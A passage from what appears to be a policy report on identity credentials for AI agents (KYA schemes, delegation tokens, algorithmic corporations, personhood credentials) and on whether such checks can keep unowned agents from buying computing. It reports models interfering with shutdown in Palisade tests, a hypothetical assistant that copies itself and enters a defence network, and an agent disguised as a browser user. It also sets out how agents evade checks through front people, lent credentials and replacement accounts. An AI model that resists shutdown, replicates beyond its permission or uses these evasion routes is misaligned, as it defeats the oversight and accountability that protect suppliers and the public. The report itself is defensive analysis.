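The methods described so far let an agent hide behind a person or company, or find a supplier that doesn't ask who it is. The opposite approach is for the agent to disclose that it is an agent and present a credential that can be traced to its principal. Companies sell checks of this kind, which they call Know Your Agent (KYA), to establish which agent is acting, for which principal, and with what authority.

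Suppliers usually learn little of this today, because most agents do not log in under their own identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards, cites an industry finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identity. Another 45.6% give them shared keys, and the rest let them use people's credentials.

### One purchase, from permission to cancellation

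Suppose Ana, who owns a small laboratory, wants an agent to rent an eight-chip server for four weeks at up to $3,000 a week. An issuer, such as a bank or an identity company, first checks who Ana is, much as it would for an ordinary account. The agent's software also has to prove which program it is. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, treats these as separate tasks. Suppliers now often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, so a supplier that knows only Ana's name cannot tell whether she or the software placed an order.

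Ana then approves the task, and the issuer gives the agent a token. The token is a short file that records whose authority the agent has, which supplier may accept the token, what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and when the permission ends. The issuer signs the file with a private key. If someone changes the spending limit from $3,000 to $30,000, the signature no longer matches.

The agent sends the token to the cloud company with its order. The company checks the signature with the issuer's public key and compares the order with the limits. A well-designed token also identifies a key that only the agent holds. The agent has to sign the order with that key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The company doesn't need to learn Ana's name, as long as the issuer can supply it if a court asks.

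Ana or the issuer can later cancel the token. If the cloud company checks with the issuer before each order, cancellation takes effect at once. If the company checks only the signature and expiry date, the token keeps working until it expires, which might be an hour later or the full four weeks. At the price assumed earlier, an hour of that server costs $16 and four weeks cost about $10,800. The company also has to link the token to the server already running, or cancellation will prevent new orders but leave that server on.

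According to South, existing standards work well when everything happens within one organisation's systems and the user is present. They are weaker when an agent works for days across several companies or passes tasks to other agents. If Ana's agent gives a second agent $500 of its allowance, and that agent gives a third one $100, each token should permit less than the previous one, and the last supplier should be able to trace the third agent to Ana. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying such a chain.

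Ana may also give her approval without considering the request. South expects that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of permission requests and start approving them by reflex.

### Schemes already under way

KYAPay, an open protocol that the payments company Skyfire launched in 2025, works much like Ana's purchase. It has one type of signed token for identity, another for payment, and a third that combines them. The identity token describes the agent and the person or business behind it, so a seller can decide whether to deal with the agent before any money moves.

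The card networks have designed similar checks. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers that work only within the cardholder's permissions. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website and the shop verifies the signature. Both networks reported live purchases by agents before the end of 2025.

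Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which launched with Mastercard and American Express among its partners, has the user sign a mandate that the agent shows to payment companies. Blycha and colleagues single it out among current approaches for taking steps towards a chain of authority that leads to a human. They listed it at version 0.2 in November 2026, so it is still an early specification.

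Visa and Mastercard launched their schemes as additions to ordinary card payments. A shop that supports the schemes can recognise a registered agent, but an agent can still fill in a checkout form as a person would and pay with a normal card number.

Registration outside payments often identifies only software. The Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tools, previously relied on letting any program register with a server and obtain credentials. South says this created large numbers of anonymous clients. The current version prefers to identify a program by a web address that its operator controls. Blycha and colleagues point out that this still does not identify the legal person responsible. An agent can buy a domain name with little more than a working mailbox, so the address might not be traceable to anyone.

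Governments are at an earlier stage. According to Blycha and colleagues, Estonia is testing ID codes for agents, and a draft law in Vietnam would let the authorities link a program's electronic identity to its owner. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems and their providers, but most agents probably fall outside it.

### What a ban on one agent would cover

A supplier can use a credential to find out whom to contact about an agent, but the credential doesn't settle what a ban on that agent would cover. A cloud company that banned Charles Parks was banning one person, whatever names he used, whereas an agent can run as several copies at once, change its tools and instructions, or switch to another company's model partway through a task.

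Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of identity for software. The last column below describes what would happen if a supplier banned an agent at each level.

| Level | What it consists of | Problem with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained parameters | It would also exclude unrelated customers who use the same model |
| Agent | The instructions, tools and credentials for a particular use | Whoever runs the agent can change them |
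| Workload | One running program on one machine | The agent can continue as another running copy |
| Delegated authority | A principal's permission, as in Ana's token | The same principal, or a new one, can grant another permission |

Special hardware could tie a credential to one machine. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that without such hardware, nobody can ensure that only one copy of an agent is using an identity.

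Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and enlist some small open-weight ones. Together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, the small models no longer exist, and nobody can say how many agents took part or which of them to ban.

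A penalty meant to change an AI agent's behaviour has to affect everything that shares the agent's goal. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If both are content as long as either succeeds, Anna can accept the punishment while Betty keeps the proceeds. Copies of an AI model might behave like the twins in either case.

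There is a little evidence that the existence of copies affects how models behave. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. The tests do not show which copies, if any, a model would treat as part of itself.

A supplier that only wants to interrupt service can ignore this question, because cancelling a credential cuts off every copy that uses it, whatever that copy's goals. Copies with other credentials are unaffected.

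### Algorithmic corporations

Arbel and colleagues propose identifying the property that agents use, instead of the agents themselves. The property would belong to a registered algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which could sign contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems would run the A-corp, but it would need an identifiable human owner, unlike the ownerless companies discussed earlier.

A public register would list each A-corp and the public keys used to check its signatures. An AI system managing the A-corp would hold the A-corp's master key and could give other agents limited tokens, for example to make purchases of up to $100. The law would treat anything an agent did with a valid token as an act of the A-corp. A supplier could check a token in a fraction of a second and would not have to work out whether it had dealt with the same copy of an agent the day before.

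A-corps would provide what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from an agent's act to a human. They argue that A-corps would also produce thick identity, a lasting unit with consistent goals that penalties can influence. An agent that controls an A-corp's money could give broad powers to a copy with different goals, and the copy might spend the money on those goals. The first agent therefore has a reason to share powers only with agents it trusts. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money and be unable to pay for computing. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to act as if it had a single set of goals, and to avoid breaking the law because a court could take its property.

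The argument assumes that agents depend on A-corps to hold property. An agent with coins in a self-held wallet could keep some of its wealth outside the A-corp, where a judgment against the corporation might not reach it. An agent might also prefer not to have an owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner who disliked how the agents used the money could withdraw all of it and close the A-corp. An agent whose goals differ from its owner's could therefore lose everything by registering.

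A ban could target a specific A-corp, but its owner could set up another. The paper predicts that registration fees and capital requirements would limit this. Knowing the owner's name would be more useful, because suppliers could then refuse all of that person's A-corps. The register would record ownership, but the paper also says that a credential need not reveal the owner to a supplier in an ordinary sale. To refuse them all, suppliers would need to search the register by owner or have the registrar do it.

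The proposal also favours limited liability, so an owner would normally risk only the money in the A-corp, and a front person could own one with almost no money in it and have little to lose. Courts could make the owner pay if the A-corp had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud, but only if the owner could be found and had money. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by Kevin Werbach for three tiers of agent registration, the highest of which requires a bond. The bond would provide money for victims even if the owner had none.

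### Agent IDs, delegation and proof of personhood

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes that the company running an AI system give an ID to each instance of it, such as a single chat session. The ID could come with information about the system, including safety certifications and past incidents. Someone who received a payment or a phone call from an agent could then report a problem to the company responsible. An ID is simpler than a corporation, but an ID for one session has little use once the session ends, and it gives a court no property to seize.

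*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes a system closer to Ana's purchase. The system uses one token for the user, another for the agent and a third for the permission that connects them. The supplier can see that the agent is not the user and can check what the user has allowed it to do.

A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are human without giving their name. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues suggest that an issuer, perhaps a government, give each person one credential after a check that software cannot pass, such as an appearance in person. Each website sees a different pseudonym for the holder, so websites cannot link a person's accounts even if they compare records with each other and the issuer. A website can still recognise a returning pseudonym, which lets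 it enforce a ban or limit each person to one account.

| Proposal | What the supplier learns | What it could ban | What an agent without a principal would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Which instance is acting and information about its system | The instance, or every instance from the company running it | A company to issue the ID |
| Authenticated delegation | Which agent is acting and what its user permits | The agent's credential or the user | A user to grant permission |
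| A-corps | Which corporation is acting and within what limits | The corporation and, if known, its owner | A human owner |
| Personhood credentials | That the credential was issued to a real person | One pseudonym at that supplier | A person eligible for a credential |

An honest issuer would turn the agent away under all four proposals. The agent could then look for a front person to supply what it lacked, or try to buy services without a credential.

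### Whether suppliers would refuse

Credentials restrict only the agents that have to show them, so registration has no effect on agents that never apply unless suppliers refuse unregistered agents by default.

Arbel and colleagues expect a business that lends money to an agent, or signs a long contract with it, to want a corporation it can sue. Such a business would have a reason to refuse an agent without one. This reason is weakest for the purchases that an agent without a principal most needs to make. A provider that sells computing by the hour and takes payment in advance loses little if the customer disappears, unless the money was stolen or the customer used the server to harm someone.

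Arbel and colleagues accept that the market alone will not be enough. Checking an agent's registration costs money and drives away customers, and a supplier that does not check can say it did not know the agent was unregistered. Some suppliers actively want anonymous business, and some agents will claim a registration they do not have. Agents can also harm people who had no chance to refuse to deal with them, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle that an agent controls.

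They therefore want the law to require agents to register before doing anything economically significant, and to require businesses to verify the registration. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm, and anyone presenting a false credential could face civil or criminal penalties. Shared liability could work even if the agent had no principal, because it would fall on the business that failed to check.

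The paper also offers a milder version limited to high-risk fields, such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. This version does not list rented computers separately, although Arbel and colleagues consider computing the resource an agent needs most. It would have to cover rented computers to restrict an agent without a principal.

Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own registration scheme, compare registration with the rules for companies, cars and ships. They argue that governments should require it from the start, because every agent deployed without registration is one more that suppliers would later have to exclude. Each supplier that refused unregistered agents would leave them with fewer places to buy.

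Their paper concedes that registration would not stop an agent from breaking into computers. It cites an Anthropic test in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the break-in trivial. Such an agent would face a registration check only when it tried to buy or sell something.

Sometimes there is no supplier that could refuse to serve an unregistered agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points to decentralised finance, where programs on public blockchains already carry out valid instructions from any address. A government could require a company that operates such a service to check registration, but it could not add that check to a program that nobody controls.

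Suppliers may also refuse agents for reasons other than a missing principal. Banks already block many agents whose owners they know, partly because they are unsure who would bear any losses. A retailer may dislike an agent that compares its prices with a rival's. Suppliers that decide on commercial grounds could turn away a registered agent that threatens their profits and accept an anonymous one that pays in advance.

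### Agents that pass as human customers

A supplier that wants to refuse unregistered agents must first recognise them. A police officer can see that a car has no number plate, but an agent without a credential may look like an ordinary customer using a web browser. South warns that agents operating a browser bypass the controls companies built for software connections, because the agents use the same pages as people.

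In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Amazon accused the AI company Perplexity of making its shopping agent look like a person using Google's Chrome browser. Amazon alleges that it blocked the agent in August 2025 and that within a day Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. Perplexity argued that its agent acts for users and should have the same access they do. If the allegations are true, one of the largest internet companies could recognise the agent for a time but could not reliably keep it out, even though it knew who made it.

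Otsuka and colleagues describe HUMAN Security's AgenticTrust, a security product that tries to judge whether to trust an automated visitor based on where it came from and who authorised it, rather than on how its network traffic looks. This should help a shop admit agents that declare themselves, but the product will have much less information about an agent that conceals what it is.

Even an accurate detector could flag more humans than agents if undeclared agents were rare. Suppose it catches 95% of undeclared agents and wrongly flags 1% of humans. If 100 of a supplier's 100,000 applicants are undeclared agents, the detector will flag 95 agents and 999 humans, so about 91% of flagged applicants will be human. Asking them all for an identity document would be much less harmful than refusing them, but the detector would still miss five agents.

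A credential scheme also has to specify which software needs a credential. Gong classifies financial agents by whether they can start or shape a transaction, not by how intelligent they are. Under this test, a simple script that controls a wallet could count as a financial agent, while a sophisticated chatbot that cannot spend money would not. A supplier that adopted the test might have to require credentials for ordinary accounting software.

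The duty that Arbel and colleagues propose is especially vulnerable to undeclared agents, because it adds no identity checks for humans acting for themselves. An agent could claim to be human, and the supplier could say it believed the claim. To prevent this, suppliers would have to ask every customer for a credential, either a delegation token from an agent or proof of personhood from a human.

That would be full refusal by default, and it would affect far more people than agents. Anyone who had lost a credential, could not get one or did not want one would be unable to buy the service. This burden might be acceptable for renting powerful chips, but it would be much harder to justify for opening an email account, even though an agent can use an email account to obtain other things.

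### Lent and stolen credentials

Even universal personhood credentials would not exclude an agent that used someone else's. A credential proves that a human obtained it, but that person may have sold it or may be letting software use it. Adler and colleagues recognise this problem but also see a legitimate use for sharing, which is to let an agent prove that a real person stands behind it without identifying them.

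Limiting each person to one credential would make large-scale abuse expensive. An agent that wanted 1,000 accounts with one supplier would need 1,000 people, which would cost $150,000 at the $150 that a RentAHuman advertisement offered for each verified financial account. An agent that needed only one account could still get it through one person, for $150 at the same rate.

The privacy of personhood credentials also protects anyone who lends one. A supplier that discovered a credential had been lent could ban the pseudonym, but it could not tell other suppliers which of their customers was the same person, and investigators would not get that person's name.

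Delegation tokens offer less privacy and more control. If a front person used them to authorise an agent at a bank, a cloud company and a registrar, the issuer's records could lead investigators to all three. The issuer could also cancel every token at once, whereas investigators today have to find each account and ask each company to close it. The agent would then need another front person or another issuer.

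Tokens also limit what a thief can do. Unlike someone with Ana's password, a thief who stole the agent's token and matching key could order only what she had approved, and only until the token expired or she cancelled it.

An intruder may be able to misuse an agent without stealing anything. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Otsuka and colleagues point out that this can change an agent's behaviour without changing its model. Ana's agent could therefore present a genuine token while following someone else's instructions. The token would pass the supplier's check, leaving the spending limit as the main protection.

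Issuers can fail too. Arbel and colleagues model their register on the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of these certificates, and created false ones for Google and other websites. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and it went bankrupt within weeks. They could exclude it quickly because a few companies make most browsers. If an issuer of agent credentials became careless or corrupt, thousands of suppliers might each have to decide whether to stop trusting it, and an agent could keep buying from those that still trusted it.

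## What an imperfect check is worth

Some agents will get past each of the checks described so far through borrowed credentials, forged passports or careless suppliers. An imperfect check can still be worth having if passing it costs an agent more than the agent earns before the supplier detects the agent.

### When an agent can pay its way

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent earns all its income through a single account, which brings in *m* dollars a day after computing costs. The supplier closes accounts at a rate of *h* per day, so an account lasts 1/*h* days on average. When an account is closed, the agent immediately buys a replacement for *C* dollars. Over the life of an average account it makes *m*/*h* dollars and then spends *C*, so its average gain per day is *m* − *hC*. It can sustain itself only if *m* exceeds *hC*.

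Suppose *m* is $40 and *C* is $200. The RentAHuman advertisement offered $150 for a verified financial account, so this value of *C* is somewhat higher. The agent breaks even if accounts last five days on average. If they last ten days, replacements cost $20 a day and the agent keeps the other $20. If they last four days, replacements cost $50 a day and the agent loses $10 a day.

| Average life of an account | Gain per day if a replacement costs $100 | If it costs $200 | If it costs $400 |
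|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 days | $35 | $30 | $20 |
| 10 days | $30 | $20 | $0 |
| 5 days | $20 | $0 | −$40 |
| 4 days | $15 | −$10 | −$60 |

The effects of closing accounts quickly and making replacements expensive multiply. Closing accounts after ten days instead of 20 adds $5 a day to the agent's costs if a replacement costs $100, but $20 a day if it costs $400. A supplier that neglects either speed or replacement price has to do extremely well on the other. If a replacement needs only an American phone verification at $0.26, the supplier would have to close accounts within about nine minutes on average to make the agent lose money. An identity that costs $10,000 but lasts three years costs the agent only about $9 a day.

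An agent that makes money on average can still go broke through bad luck, because an account may close before it has earned the cost of the next one. Insurers face the same problem, since their premiums are steady but claims arrive at random, so a standard result from insurance mathematics applies. If closures are random, the probability that an agent with no savings will eventually be unable to afford a replacement is *hC*/*m*. With accounts that last ten days on average, that is 20/40, or 50%. With $1,000 saved, the probability falls below 0.2%. A supplier therefore does the most damage by closing a new agent's first accounts quickly.

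The model fails for an agent that steals the resources it uses. A $200 replacement hardly matters compared with the sums taken with METR's stolen key, and an agent running on hijacked computers may have no account to close.

The model also fails when the agent has outside funding. An agent that loses $10 a day can continue for a year if somebody gives it $3,650, and a hidden principal who wants the agent's work for reasons other than profit may be willing to pay that.

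Holding many accounts at once changes the agent's risk more than it changes the average outcome. An agent with ten accounts still has income when one closes, and builds up savings faster. But if the supplier notices that all ten share a device or a payment card, it can close them together, and the agent then needs $2,000 at once. The three quantities also affect one another. An account that earns more may attract attention sooner, and front people may charge more once they have seen accounts close.

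### Why four checks can be little better than one

Mediocre identity checks appear to give strong protection when an agent must pass several of them. An agent trying to get a bank account, a server, a domain name and a job faces four checks. If it has a 50% chance of passing each, and the results are independent, it has a 6.25% chance of passing all four (0.5⁴).

Now suppose that half of all agents have found a front person who will show genuine documents to anyone, and the other half have found nobody. Each check alone still lets half the agents through. But the same half pass every time, so all four checks together also let through 50%, and the last three stop no additional agents.

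Reality probably lies between these cases. If a quarter of agents have such a front person and the rest have a one-in-three chance of passing each check, half of all agents would still pass any single check, and about 26% would pass all four.

Repeated attempts weaken the layers further. An agent with a 6.25% chance of passing all four checks has a 48% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts. It may not have to start again each time, since a bank account stays open while the agent looks for a cloud company with lax checks. If every pass remains valid, the agent needs only eight applications on average, two for each check.

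Layers of checks add the most protection when they depend on different things. If a bank, a cloud provider and a registrar all inspect the same passport, they provide little more protection than one check. A spending limit or a search for unusual activity can stop an agent even when the person fronting for it passes the passport check.

### Most alarms would be false

Agents without a principal may be much rarer among applicants than the undeclared agents in the earlier example. Suppose such agents submit 100 of a million applications, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of humans. It would catch 99 agents and flag 9,999 people, so only about one in 102 flagged applications would come from an agent.

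The harm to wrongly flagged people depends on what the supplier does next. If each spends $10 worth of time finding a document, the total cost is about $100,000, or roughly $1,000 for each agent caught. If each loses an account worth $500 to them, the cost is about $50,500 per agent caught.

A second test of the same quality would reduce the false alarms to about 100 people and still catch 98 agents, again assuming that the tests' errors are independent. But someone who fails the first test because their name is spelled differently on two documents will probably fail the second for the same reason.

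If such agents become common, a larger share of the alarms will be correct. With 10,000 agents in a million applications, the same detector would catch 9,900 agents and wrongly flag 9,900 people. Half the alarms would be correct, so a check that would be oppressive today could become reasonable after a large outbreak.

### People who cannot pass

Some people would fail even if the detector made no errors, because they have no identification to show. The World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official identification in 2021, roughly half of them children. About 3.3 billion had no government-recognised digital identity they could use for online transactions. Most of those without any identification lived in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, so a worldwide rule would exclude far more people in some countries than in others.

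People with good documents can also lose services when a bank decides that they are not worth the risk. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures released in 2023 by the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. The totals do not show how many of the customers had done anything wrong. Banks often have to keep quiet about suspected crimes, which makes mistakes hard to challenge.

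Charities have had similar trouble. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association of non-profits, two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad reported problems with banks, mostly delayed transfers, higher fees and extra demands for documents. About 6% had lost an account. Banks do this because a regulator may fine them for one bad customer but seldom for turning away a good one. Arbel and colleagues propose shared liability for businesses that serve unregistered agents, which could give other suppliers the same incentive.

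### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people posting on their message boards. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2012), users could still post under a nickname, but the site had to establish their real identity, usually by having a credit-rating agency confirm details such as their name and resident registration number, a national identity number. The site kept the record for as long as the post stayed up and for six months afterwards. The rule covered 35 sites in 2007 and about 150 after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users in 2009.

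The law was meant to reduce abuse, and the early evidence was mildly encouraging. Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* compared posts on two political forums in the 60 days before and after the law. On a forum where people used nicknames, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16% to 3.71%, whereas it had risen over the same period a year earlier. The share with slanderous expressions fell from 31% to about 28% (calculated from the paper's post counts, which do not match its printed figure of 22.73%). On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, swearing hardly changed.

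The improvement may partly reflect who was posting. Cho and Kim followed people who had used swear words before the law took effect, and found that those who posted once a month swore less afterwards, while the heaviest posters swore more. Woo, Nah and Choi's *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system on internet bulletin boards* (2010) found that abuse declined in replies but not in original posts, and that people wrote fewer of both. The study covered only ten days on each side of the change.

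Later results were worse for the rule. According to the American journalism institute Poynter (2012), a study by the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that the rule had reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) compared comments on 26 sites during the April 2012 election campaign, when some news sites had stopped verifying users and others had not. It found that mandatory verification did not reduce insults and was even associated with more of them. Insults were less common when people chose to comment through their social media profiles. The sites chose whether to keep verifying, so they may have differed in other ways too.

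Verification may do more for other kinds of speech. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* reports that after a Chinese investment platform introduced real-name verification, the quality of its information improved relative to a rival that introduced verification at a different time. The evidence from South Korea, however, supports at most a small early reduction in abuse.

The drawbacks of South Korea's real-name system became obvious in July 2011, when hackers stole the details of more than 35 million users, in a country of about 49 million people, from SK Communications, which ran the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld. Yoon (2011) reported in The Korea Times that the stolen data included names, phone numbers and encoded resident registration numbers. Within weeks the government was planning to scrap the system, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea*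 (2011).

The rule only partly explains why the company held so much data. Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites verified identities at registration before the law, and the regulator did not apply the rule to social networks. But the rule did require sites to collect and keep identity records, which thieves could steal and use to impersonate people. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), by a campaigner who testified against the rule, says the records stolen in 2011 and 2012 outnumbered the country's population. When identity numbers circulate this widely, entering one is weak evidence of who someone is.

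Koreans could also avoid identity checks by using foreign sites. Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech* explains that Google disabled uploads and comments on YouTube's Korean site instead of verifying users, and that Koreans could still upload and comment by changing their country setting. The regulator did not block YouTube or penalise Google, while Korean companies continued to pay for verification and security.

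On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, but found that the authorities could do this by tracing internet addresses, removing illegal posts and punishing offenders afterwards. Anyone determined to hide could use another person's name and number. The judges saw no evidence that the rule had significantly reduced abuse, but it discouraged lawful criticism, drove users to foreign sites and increased the risk of leaks. It also shut out foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no registration number.

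Many South Koreans still supported real names for online comments after the rule ended. In an October 2019 poll, 69.5% of respondents were in favor, according to Son and Jeong's *인터넷 실명제* ("internet real-name system", 2019), a published debate between an opponent and a supporter. The poll followed a celebrity's death that many people blamed on malicious comments. In December 2022 the Constitutional Court upheld identity checks on public institutions' own message boards by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

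The court's concern for anonymous speech applies much less to someone renting eight advanced chips than to someone criticising the government, but its practical objections apply to both. A cloud company's customers can also borrow a name or move abroad, and its identity records would be just as attractive to thieves. A supplier can reduce the risk from theft by keeping proof that a customer passed a check and deleting the passport image, though investigators would then have less information.

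### Whether checks stop only weak agents

One objection to identity checks is that an agent capable of serious harm will also be capable of passing them, so they stop only agents that hardly matter. This is partly true, because if stronger models replace weaker ones, a check that blocks most agents this year may block few of them next year.

But agents are better at some tasks than others. Mythos 5 could break into a company but could not raise the money for a phone number. If every email provider had required one, it might have had to give up on that plan. An agent also has to keep passing checks for as long as it needs new accounts, and in the persistence model, a modest cost repeated often enough can bankrupt an agent that passes every check.

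Delay adds to the cost of replacing an account. If the agent in the model waits three days for each new account and spends $40 a day on its server in the meantime, each replacement costs $320 instead of $200. Accounts then have to last eight days instead of five for the agent to break even.

The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose an agent doubles its number of copies every week. If a check delays it by four weeks, it will have one-sixteenth as many copies as it otherwise would when cloud companies begin to verify their customers again. If the companies never do so, the agent still reaches the same size four weeks later, and the check prevents only the harm it would have done in between.

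Delaying an agent doesn't reduce the harm if it can prepare unnoticed and then do all its damage at once. An agent that needs an extra month to open accounts before an hour-long theft still steals just as much. The delay helps only if it gives someone a chance to notice the preparation.

Account records can be useful even when the name on them is false, because a shared payment card or device can link one bad account to others. A supplier that knows of one bad account may then be able to find the others and close them all at once, which disrupts the agent much more than losing them one at a time.

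Records are useless if nobody examines them or if they are held in a country that won't share them. They can also mislead investigators. The requests made with METR's stolen key appeared to come from METR, so an investigator who trusted the name on the account would have started by investigating the victim. An agent that uses each stolen identity once, with a new device and a new source of money, leaves little evidence linking those identities to each other.

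A check can do harm if it leads a supplier to monitor customers less closely once they have passed. Suppose a cloud company stops monitoring its verified customers because it believes it has kept the agents out. The few agents that got through could then keep their accounts for months. If an account lasts 100 days instead of ten, the daily cost of a $200 identity falls from $20 to $2.
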